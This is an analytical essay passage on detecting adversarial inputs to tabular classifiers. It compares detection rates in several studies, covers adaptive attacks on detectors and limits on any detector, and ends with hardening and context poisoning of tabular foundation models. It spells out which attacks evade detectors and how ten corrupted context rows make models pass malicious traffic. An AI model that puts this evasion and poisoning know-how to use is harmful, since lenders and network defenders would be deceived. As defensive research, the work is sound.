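Per-class detectors caught only a minority of feature-coherent attacks in the one experiment that ran them directly on a table's features. Itzhakev and colleagues measured how many adversarial records CSAD's isolation forests and autoencoders flagged. The forests caught nearly all the records altered by the boundary attack on two of the three tables. Both detectors missed most of the records from transfer attacks that change only the most important features. These transfer attacks do more than the boundary attack to keep a record consistent.

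### Detection rates by table

These rates come from the September 2025 version of the preprint. The false positive rates are the autoencoder's, and the forests were set to match them.

| Table | False positive rates of the two classes | Boundary attack | Transfer attacks guided by feature importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 0.73% and 4.99% | 100% (forest) | At most about 25% (either detector) |
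| Intensive-care patients | 3.06% and 3.58% | 95–97% (forest) | Under 30% (forest) |
| Video transmissions | 0.07% and 1.45% | – | Close to 0% |

On the video table, the detectors flag about the same share of transfer attacks as of benign records, so they do about as well as random flagging. On the other two tables, they do better than random but still miss at least 70% of the attacks.

The p-values in the appendix allow a rough reconstruction of some other rates. If the tests pool the four classifiers, the forest flagged about a third of HopSkipJump records on both the Twitter and intensive-care tables. For the transfer attack with random features, it flagged about 17% of records on the Twitter table and 60% to 70% on the intensive-care table.

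The same appendix casts doubt on the forest's near-zero rates on video data. It reports that HopSkipJump differs slightly from the random transfer attack, but differs so much from the attack guided by gradient boosting that the p-value rounds to zero. These results can't both be true if the forest flagged almost nothing from either transfer attack. The autoencoder's tests don't have this conflict.

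### Why the boundary attack is easy to catch

On the Twitter table, the query-based attacks changed about 103 of the 109 editable features, while the transfer attacks changed about 7. The boundary attack works in small random steps but used only about 300 queries per record there, compared with about 120,000 for HopSkipJump, so its records had probably not moved far from their heavily altered starting points. A 100% detection rate on such records is weak evidence that the detectors would catch a more careful attacker.

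On the intensive-care table, the forest caught 95% to 97% of the boundary attack's records, even though every attack used regression models to correct four dependent features. Itzhakev and colleagues do not report detection rates without this correction, so its effect is unknown.

The low rates for the transfer attacks are harder to reconcile with the argument for per-class detection. A Twitter record with 7 changed features keeps its original values in the other 108, so it should still resemble its original class and stand out in its predicted one. The target classifiers were about 90% accurate. If each class followed a bell curve, that accuracy would correspond to means 2.56 standard deviations apart, and the per-class test would catch 73% of attacked records at a 5% false positive rate.

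Dilution could explain most of the gap. If only one of 115 independent features separated the classes, a test using squared distance from the class mean would catch about 11% of attacks. This is only a guide, because real features are not independent and vary in how well they separate the classes, but the measured rate of at most 25% is much closer to 11% than to 73%.

### Combining success and detection

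Itzhakev and colleagues calculated detection rates only for records that had fooled the classifier. An attacker cares about the share of all attempts that fool the classifier and also pass the detector:

share that gets through = success rate × (1 − detection rate)

The table applies this to attacks on the gradient-boosting classifiers.

| Table | Attack | Fools the classifier | Flagged, of those that do | Gets through |
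|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Boundary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Twitter | HopSkipJump | 100% | About a third (reconstructed) | About two thirds |
| Twitter | Transfer, random forest's features | 85.7% | At most about 25% | At least about 64% |
| Intensive care | Boundary | 98.6% | 95–97% | 3–5% |
| Intensive care | Transfer, random forest's features | 40.5% | Under 30% | Over 28% |
| Video | Transfer, random forest's features | 49.8% | Close to 0% | Close to 50% |

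The boundary attack succeeds most often on the first two tables without a detector, but it is the weakest of the attacks shown when there is one.

The Twitter transfer attack in the third row is the worst case for the defender, because it needs only one query and succeeds almost as often as the query-based attacks. Its success depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the features. Against the four Twitter classifiers, choosing features at random succeeded in 2.7% to 13.7% of attempts, while the versions guided by feature importance succeeded in 20.3% to 85.7%.

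A defender could flag any record that either the forest or the autoencoder flags. If each catches at most 25%, together they catch at most 50%, even if they never catch the same record, and at least 43% of attempts still get through. The false positive rate could also nearly double.

These shares exclude records that the target or the substitute misclassified before the attack, so an attacker whose own record is unusual may do better or worse.

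The time these attacks take is unlikely to deter attackers. On average, a query-based attack took 518 seconds per record and a transfer attack took 244 seconds. But 240 seconds of the transfer attack went on training the attacker's models, which only has to be done once, so each further record takes about 3 seconds.

### The class the attacker wants

An average over both classes can hide a detector's complete failure on one of them. In the June 2025 version of the preprint, both detectors flagged all the HopSkipJump records in the non-hateful class and none in the hateful class when the target was gradient boosting or LightGBM. On video data, neither detector flagged any of the boundary attack's records in the high-resolution class.

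Attackers usually want their records assigned to one particular class. Someone who alters a loan application wants it approved, so the lender should judge CSAD by the detector for approved applications alone. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked equal numbers of records from each class, which suits a general comparison but not a case like this.

The September false positive rates for the two Twitter classes also differ by a factor of about seven, so a gap in their detection rates could come from the thresholds. A fair comparison would first set both detectors to the same false positive rate.

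The transfer attacks on the video random forest probably succeeded for only one class, in which case the near-zero detection rates for that model apply to only one of the two detectors.

### Two versions with opposite results

The June and September versions disagree about the autoencoder so strongly that they support opposite advice.

| | June 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, transfer attacks on Twitter data | 100% for most | At most about 40% |
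| Autoencoder, most attacks on video data | 85–100% | Close to 0% |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.5 | 2 |
| False positive rates, Twitter (other users, hateful users) | 2.0%, 1.1% | 0.73%, 4.99% |
| False positive rates, video (low resolution, high resolution) | 1.4%, 0.2% | 0.07%, 1.45% |
| Better detector, according to the discussion | Autoencoder | Isolation forest |

A higher threshold does not seem to explain why the detectors caught fewer attacks. It would also have flagged far fewer benign records, but the false positive rates fell for only two of the four classes in the table and rose for the other two. June's false positive rates were also very low for a threshold only half a standard deviation above the mean, so the 0.5 may have been a misprint.

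The description of the data preparation also changed, but the SHAP results are identical in both versions. Those results depend on the classifiers and the adversarial records, so both were probably unchanged. The difference most likely lies in the autoencoders or in how their inputs were scaled, since an autoencoder's squared error, like L₂, depends on scale. Itzhakev and colleagues do not explain the change.

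On video data, the false positive rates of the two classes also nearly swap between the versions. Someone may have relabelled the classes, or one version may have sent records to the wrong class's detector. Sending records to the wrong detector would matter a great deal for a per-class method, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which happened.

The September results are better to use because they are later and probably the ones in the journal. Itzhakev and colleagues' abstract there, published in January 2026, follows the September wording. Parts of the September discussion still describe the June results, such as several transfer attacks on video data having anomalous feature values but fairly normal SHAP values. The new figure shows the reverse.

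Itzhakev and colleagues have released their code, trained classifiers and adversarial records, so anyone can check this for the two public tables. Until somebody does, I would not choose between the two detectors on this evidence.

### Where feature values and SHAP values disagree

The SHAP range rule flags a record if any feature pushed the classifier's output unusually far for the predicted class. It often catches attacks that the feature-based detectors miss, and vice versa.

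| Table | Classifier | Attack | Detectors on feature values | SHAP range rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | XGBoost | Boundary | 100% (forest) | 26.4% |
| Intensive care | Random forest | Boundary | 95–97% (forest) | 0.1% |
| Video | Gradient boosting | Transfer, XGBoost's features | Close to 0% | 90.3% |
| Video | Random forest | Transfer, random forest's features | Close to 0% | 79.0% |
| Twitter | Gradient boosting | Transfer, random forest's features | At most about 25% | 25.6% |
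| Intensive care | Gradient boosting | Transfer, random forest's features | Under 30% | 3.5% |

(The text of the preprint credits the 90.3% to the attack guided by LightGBM's features, but the table of results gives that attack 51.4%.)

The pattern may arise because a tree ensemble's output changes only when a value crosses a threshold. An attack that shifts a hundred features can therefore produce a very odd record in which no single feature has an unusual effect on the output. An attack that shifts a few important features can leave every value ordinary while those features push the output further than they normally do for that class.

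This is a reason to run both kinds of check, but the case is weaker because the SHAP rule's false positive rate is unknown and both kinds sometimes do poorly against the same attack. For the Twitter attack in the fifth row, the forest and the autoencoder each catch at most about 25% of successful records, and the SHAP rule catches 25.6%. Between about 21% and 64% of all attempts fool the classifier and pass all three checks, depending on how much the records caught by each check overlap.

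The SHAP rule added very little on the intensive-care table, where it usually caught less than 7% of adversarial records. Itzhakev and colleagues suggest that attacks look less anomalous on this table because many of its features are immutable, which limits how many changes an attack can make.

### Does consistency cost the attacker anything?

Network traffic offers a cleaner test of what happens when an attacker repairs a record's dependent features. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) examines eight exact relations between features of network connections, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test record satisfied all eight. After an attack, an average of 74% to 93% of altered records, taken over the relations, broke a relation that involved a changed feature. Even with small changes, the share was 74% to 81%.

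Checking these relations would catch most such records with no false positives on that test set, and would need neither a model nor a predicted class. But the check stops working once the attacker recalculates the dependent features after every step. The researchers reran the attacks with this recalculation and measured how many malicious connections the classifiers still recognised. These are the results for SimBA, a query-based attack, at the largest perturbation size.

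| Classifier | Recognised, without repair | Recognised, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 18.7% | 20.7% |

Repairing the records made almost no difference to the attack's success. The attack barely worked on the tree ensembles with or without the repair, so the neural network results are the informative ones. There, the attacker could make the records consistent with almost no loss of success. It is reasonable to expect the same wherever the formulas are known, as with a debt-to-income ratio. The experiment did not include a per-class detector, so it does not show whether the repaired records would look normal for their predicted class.

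### Other detectors on network and sensor data

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues at the University of Málaga, 2025) compares several kinds of detector on two much narrower tables. One describes electric-vehicle charging sessions with 6 features, and the other holds readings from a simulated clean room with 11. The classifiers had to recognise faults, theft and other abnormal events. The researchers crafted four transfer attacks on a substitute neural network. They changed only continuous features and kept each one within its valid range, which makes the values possible but does not preserve the relations between features.

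They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged records that are adversarial. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Uses the classifier's answer? | Charging sessions | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest fitted to all classes | No | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| GAN, reconstruction error | No | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| MANDA | Yes | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
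| MANDA's neighbour comparison alone | Yes | 0.29–0.47 | 0.08–0.64 |
| CatBoost trained on adversarial records | No | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

The global detectors in the first two rows did badly. Flagging every record would score 0.33 if a fifth of the test records were adversarial. MANDA comes closest to a per-class detector, since it checks the classifier's label against the record's neighbours. On the charging data, it was no better overall than the global forest. On the clean-room data, it was worse for tree ensembles (0.00 to 0.23) and better for neural networks (0.42 to 0.57). So the class comparison gave no consistent advantage here, though the detectors differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

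The test was also unusually hard. The changes ranged from 0.01 to 0.91 on the researchers' scale, and the smallest ones rarely fooled a classifier. At 0.01, the share of abnormal charging sessions that the CatBoost classifier recognised fell only from 92.1% to about 91.8%. The detectors therefore had to find many records that were almost identical to benign ones and that the classifier still got right, whereas Itzhakev and colleagues excluded such failed attacks.

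Meskini and colleagues trained the CatBoost detector in the last row, a tree ensemble, to separate altered records from unaltered ones. Its training data included examples from only two of the four attacks, and it also detected the other two. But all four attacks follow the gradient of the same kind of substitute network, so they probably leave similar traces. The result does not show that the detector would detect an attack that recalculates dependent features or imitates the predicted class.

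*Understanding and Detecting Adversarial Examples in IoT Networks* (Danesh, Sapireddy and Rahman, 2025) reports detecting almost 100% of altered packets in traffic from a network of surveillance cameras when the attacker did not take the detector into account. The detector uses how the values in an autoencoder's hidden layers cluster. It does not compare a packet with its predicted class. The attack also made normal traffic look malicious, which is the opposite of what most attackers want.

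Two detectors from July 2026 also reach at least 0.99 on every reported measure for traffic from several household devices. They target an attack that turns packet sequences into images, alters the images and converts them back. One detector looks for reconstruction errors concentrated in the part of the image that encodes the time between packets, and the other checks those times directly. Neither uses the predicted class. Both designs rely on knowledge of where this attack leaves traces, which a lender facing an unknown attacker would not have.

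### What the alarms would look like

Suppose a lender processes a million applications, of which 100 are adversarial. Its detector catches 25% of the adversarial applications and has a false positive rate of 3%. That 25% is about the best CSAD achieved against importance-guided attacks on Twitter data.

| | Adversarial | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 29,997 | 30,022 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 969,903 | 969,978 |
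| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About one alarm in 1,200 is for an adversarial application. At ten minutes per file, loan officers would spend about 5,000 hours to find 25 adversarial applications, and the detectors would miss the other 75.

The detector still does better than chance. If the loan officers picked 30,022 files at random, they would expect to find three adversarial ones, and checking the flagged files instead finds about eight times as many. The flags could be useful as one signal among several, for instance to decide which stated incomes to verify automatically, but they are far too weak to justify rejecting anyone.

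Even if the detector caught all 100 adversarial applications, there would still be about 300 false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 25%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0025%. To set such a threshold, a lender would need held-out scores from at least 40,000 approved applications. The 3% false positive rate is also optimistic if it excludes benign applications that the classifier gets wrong. An earlier example, with a classifier that was right 80% of the time, had an overall false positive rate of 12%. At that rate, the 25 real alarms would come with about 120,000 false ones.

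## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

Itzhakev and colleagues did not design any of their seven attacks to get past CSAD, so its detection rates are for attackers who targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attack also accounts for the detector. An attacker who knows about CSAD can still use any of the seven attacks, so CSAD's worst result against them is the most protection it could offer against that attacker.

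That worst result can differ greatly from the best one. On the Twitter table, the boundary attack never got past the isolation forest. But the transfer attack guided by XGBoost's feature importance fooled the gradient-boosting classifier in 82.4% of attempts, and both detectors missed nearly all of those records.

AURORA, the open-source testing tool of Silva and colleagues, reports both the worst case and the average over its five attack methods. This is good practice, but a stronger attack may exist outside these five, and AURORA's robustness score covers only the classifier.

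In recent studies of attacks on tabular data, Djilani and colleagues ran their main experiments on classifiers without a detector, as did Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. Neither group tested a per-class detector against an attacker who knows about it, nor did Itzhakev and colleagues, so the most direct evidence comes from studies of images.

### What happened to image detectors

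*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) compares ten detectors and concludes that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Many of the detectors failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The paper also concludes that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

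A 2020 re-evaluation by Tramèr and others found more failures. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Tramèr writes that the two re-evaluations completely broke many published detectors. Defences that don't rely on detection have a similar record. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) that only a handful of the hundreds of defences proposed for neural networks held up. They blame weak attacks, which miss existing adversarial examples and so make a vulnerable network look robust.

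Given this history, a high detection rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a detector will withstand an attacker who knows about it. The history doesn't prove that per-class detectors for tables will fail, because an attacker can change any pixel of an image but not every column of a table. If an adaptive attack gets through less often than an ordinary transfer attack under the same limits, it is too weak to show anything about the detector.

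### A white-box test of a per-class detector

Wang and colleagues tested their class-conditional GAN against an attacker who knew the classifier, the GAN and the detection rule. They used the version that adds the logarithms of two probabilities. The attacker searched for images that would both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with the detector's false positive rate set to 14%.

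With no limit on the size of the changes, the attacker got every image past both the classifier and the detector. This result overstates the detector's weakness, because unlimited changes could turn a picture of a cat into an ordinary picture of a dog, for which "dog" is the right answer. The results under a size limit are more informative, but Wang and colleagues give them only as a plot. Attackers who ignored the detector almost never got past it at any size tested, while those who knew about it did, though they needed larger changes and more computation than they would have to fool the classifier alone.

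The detector thus made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Its false positive rate was also high. At the 2% rate used in the loan examples, it would flag fewer images of every kind, making attacks easier.

Defenders could run the same kind of test on CSAD. Its autoencoders are neural networks, like the GAN. Its isolation forests have no gradient to follow, but neither do the tree ensembles that Itzhakev and colleagues regularly fooled with attacks that don't need one.

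### The limit for any detector

However good a detector is, it can't separate records that are distributed alike. Let P be the distribution of benign records with a given predicted class, and Q the distribution of the attacker's records with the same predicted class. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of records A:

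TV(P, Q) = max_A |Q(A) − P(A)|

The records that a detector flags form one such set. Its probability under Q is the detection rate, and its probability under P is the false positive rate. It follows that

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and adversarial records within a class is 0.2, a detector with a 2% false positive rate can catch at most 22% of the adversarial records, whatever model it uses and however much data it has. An adaptive attacker tries to reduce this distance, which may already be small if the classes overlap.

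A detector can have a low detection rate without having reached this limit. On the video table, CSAD's autoencoders and isolation forests caught almost none of the records from one transfer attack on gradient boosting, while the SHAP range rule caught 90.3%. If that rule's false positive rate is as low as the earlier estimate of under 1%, the distance must be about 0.9 for at least one predicted class. These records were easy to tell apart from benign ones, but the two feature-based detectors failed to do so.

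The limit applies to detectors that use only the record. A lender can get around it by collecting more information, such as a payslip or a tax record. This adds a feature to the table, which can never reduce the total variation distance.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr proved a different kind of limit, on how believable a detector's results are. He treats the classifier and the detector as one system that returns either a class or a flag. The system is robust on a record up to distance ε if it classifies the unaltered record correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. One can convert any such system into a classifier that never flags, is robust up to ε/2, and makes no more errors.

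The loan example shows how. Suppose the lender's system is robust to any change in two features, and an applicant has changed one. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on the application. If it returns a class, use that class.
2. If it flags the application, look through all the records that differ from it in at most one feature, find one that the system does not flag, and use the class of that record.

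The search always finds at least one candidate, because the applicant's honest record is among them. Any candidate differs from the application in at most one feature, and the application differs from the honest record in one, so the candidate differs from the honest record in at most two. The system is robust at that distance, so the class it returns for the candidate is correct. Tramèr compares this to the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

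The search in the second step may take far too long to be practical, so the theorem does not give defenders a usable classifier. It also does not prove that good detectors are impossible. Tramèr uses it to check published claims. Researchers do not know how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each input, and a lack of data seems to be the limit instead. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than the best one known, then either the detector is a breakthrough or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

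Of 14 published image detectors, 12 implied such a classifier, including four described in earlier sections. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Accuracy under attack that its results imply | Best known classifier at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | At least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | At least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | At least 80% | 44% |
| Miller and colleagues | At least 75% | 30% |

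The figures in each row are all for changes half as large as those the detector was tested on. Tramèr calculated the middle column by subtracting the detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This assumes that the attacks in each paper were close to the worst possible, an assumption he thinks is wrong in most cases.

The same calculation can be applied to CSAD. The gradient-boosting classifier for Twitter users has an error rate of 9%, the false positive rate is at most 5%, and the forest missed none of the boundary attack's records, which had about 103 changed features. If these rates held in the worst case, they would imply a classifier that is right at least 86% of the time after an attacker has changed any 51 features. The transfer attacks that got through with about 7 changes refute this. The calculation can't be done for Devos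 and colleagues' OC-score, because they report areas under the ROC curve instead of pairs of error rates.

### How far the theorem applies to tables

Tramèr's theorem holds for any metric, and many distances for tabular data are metrics. Examples are the number of changed features, and a scaled Euclidean distance for numerical features plus a count of mismatches for categorical ones. The theorem still applies when some features are immutable, since a change to one can count as infinitely large.

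The effort needed to change a record is often not a metric, because a metric has to be the same in both directions. A person can close a credit account in an afternoon but needs ten years to rebuild ten years of history on it. The proof goes from the honest record to the altered one and then to the candidate, so it fails if the second step takes much more effort than its reverse.

The theorem is also of little use when attackers change very few features, because it halves the distance. If a detector catches every change to a single feature, the theorem implies only that some classifier withstands half a change, which means it classifies unaltered records correctly. The applicant who overstates only their income changes one feature, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt a claim that a detector catches every such applicant.

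Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 implies a detector robust up to ε. The proof requires a record halfway between the original and the altered one. Such a record always exists for images under the usual distances, but not when the attacker switches a loan's purpose from one category to another. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore less closely linked for tables than for images.

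### What immutable features are worth

A defender can reply that these limits ignore immutable features, such as a past bankruptcy, which tie an application to its original class.

The total variation bound supports this reply. Whatever the attacker does to the mutable features, the distance between whole records is at least as large as the distance between their immutable parts. The defender can estimate the distance between the immutable parts, TV, by training a classifier on those features alone. If the classes are equally large and the attackers are typical of their original class, the best classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. An accuracy of 70% would therefore mean a distance of at least 0.4.

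In practice this may not help much. A detector could reach that difference of 0.4 by catching 70% of attacks at a false positive rate of 30%, which no lender would accept. If its scores on the immutable features follow two bell curves of equal width, one for attacks and one for honest applicants, the same detector would catch only about 16% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2%. A detector that relies on past bankruptcies would also flag honest applicants who have recovered from one.

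Itzhakev and colleagues do not report how well immutable features predict the class, but their three tables allow a rough test. If the number of immutable features mattered most, detection should be best on the video table and worst on the Twitter table.

| | Twitter users | Intensive-care patients | Video transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable features | 6 of 115 (5%) | 29 of 74 (39%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
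| Boundary attack: fools the classifier | 100% | 99–100% | 66–83% |
| HopSkipJump: fools the classifier | 100% | 98–99% | 50–68% |
| Boundary attack: flagged by the forest | 100% | 95–97% | At most about 25% |
| Transfer attacks guided by feature importance: flagged | At most about 25% | Under 30% | Close to 0% |

Detection was in fact worst on the video table. One reason may be that an attacker who can edit only nine features leaves most of the record unchanged, so an isolation forest or autoencoder that weighs all features together gives it a low anomaly score. The fixed features help a detector only if their values are unusual for the predicted class, which cannot be judged from how many there are.

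The query-based attacks fooled the video classifiers less often, which fits the idea that immutable features protect the classifier itself. But those classifiers were also the most accurate, and 29 immutable features did almost nothing to stop the same attacks on the intensive-care table. The three tables differ in so many ways that we can conclude only that a high share of immutable features does not guarantee good detection.

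### Costs and traces

Some changes are possible but expensive. An attacker can type a higher income into a form for free, but producing a convincing payslip costs money, and paying off a debt costs the full amount. An attacker with a fixed budget can't always afford the changes that would make a record look ordinary for its predicted class. Itzhakev and colleagues use the number of changed features as a rough stand-in for cost. The transfer attacks on Twitter users change far fewer features than the query-based ones, and they are also the ones that CSAD tends to miss.

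Query-based attacks also leave evidence in the lender's logs. The table shows the average number of queries per record and the range across the four classifiers.

| | Twitter users | Intensive-care patients | Video transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 275–310 | 902–3,532 | 57,628–60,173 |
| HopSkipJump | About 120,000 | 119,231–121,633 | 16,311–118,374 |
| Transfer attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

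If a lender allowed each person ten quote requests per day, HopSkipJump would need about 33 years for one Twitter-sized record, and the boundary attack would need about a month. The limit works only if the lender can tell which requests come from the same person. Returning a verdict without a score would not stop either attack, since neither needs the score.

Rate limits and CSAD therefore work best against query-based attacks and do little against transfer attacks. A transfer attack can still leave traces if the attacker trains the substitute model on the target's answers, as Nassiri and colleagues did. Itzhakev and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already had similar data with true labels. In that case, the lender's log contains only a single ordinary application.

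### Detection together with a hardened classifier

If the detector misses most transfer attacks, the classifier has to resist them. Hardening the classifier can also help a detector by forcing the attacker to make larger changes, as the global detectors' better results on GROOT suggested. But OC-score did slightly worse on GROOT than on XGBoost, possibly because the records that still fool a hardened classifier look more like genuine members of the predicted class.

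Djilani and colleagues studied how to harden tabular foundation models. Like the density model ICED, these models are trained in advance on artificial tables and then use real records as context. For example, a lender supplies past loans with their outcomes, and the model classifies new applications without further training. Defenders can harden such a model by retraining its weights on altered records, or they can leave the weights alone and replace records in the context with altered versions that keep their correct labels.

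They attacked two such models with CAA, which keeps a record's dependent features consistent. The table shows the share of positive cases (such as loans the lender should reject) that the model TabPFNv2 still recognised.

| | Loans | Intensive care | Phishing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.7% | 70.7% | 97.1% |
| Attack, no hardening | 9.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Attack, retrained weights | 12.0% | 31.1% | 31.2% |
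| Attack, altered context | 41.2% | 51.5% | 69.4% |

Altering the context helped far more than retraining, and accuracy on unaltered loans fell only from 68.1% to 67.5%. The other model, TabICL, gave similar results. An older network, TabTransformer, did better still after ordinary adversarial training, recognising 69.9% of the bad loans under attack. However, the same training left another network, TabNet, unable to recognise any bad loans, even without an attack.

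The experiment also shows that testing only against a weak attack can make a defence look successful when it isn't. When Djilani and colleagues altered the context with CAPGD, the faster and weaker first stage of CAA, the model recognised 94.7% of phishing links under CAPGD. Under the full CAA it recognised 25.9%, almost the same as without hardening.

On the loan data, the attack lowers recognition by 51 percentage points without hardening and by 19 with the altered context. If a per-class detector then caught a quarter of the records that the attack had pushed through, the loss would fall to about 14 points. This assumes that the detector works as well with a hardened model as with an ordinary one, which nobody in these studies measured.

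A lender who combines the detector with a hardened context should fit the detector to the original records, because the hardened context contains approved applications altered to look like rejected ones. A detector fitted to that context would learn that such applications are normal for the "approve" class and would miss the attacks it is meant to catch.

Tampering is another reason to keep the detector's benign records separate from the model's context. Nassiri and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on two tables of network traffic, with 2,000 labelled connections as context. Corrupting ten of these connections made the models label 96% to 100% of specially marked malicious connections as benign, while their accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed very high. If a per-class detector takes its benign records from the same store as the context, an attacker who corrupts that store can compromise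 the detector too. A separate store, with a record of where each row came from, would at least force the attacker to break into both.
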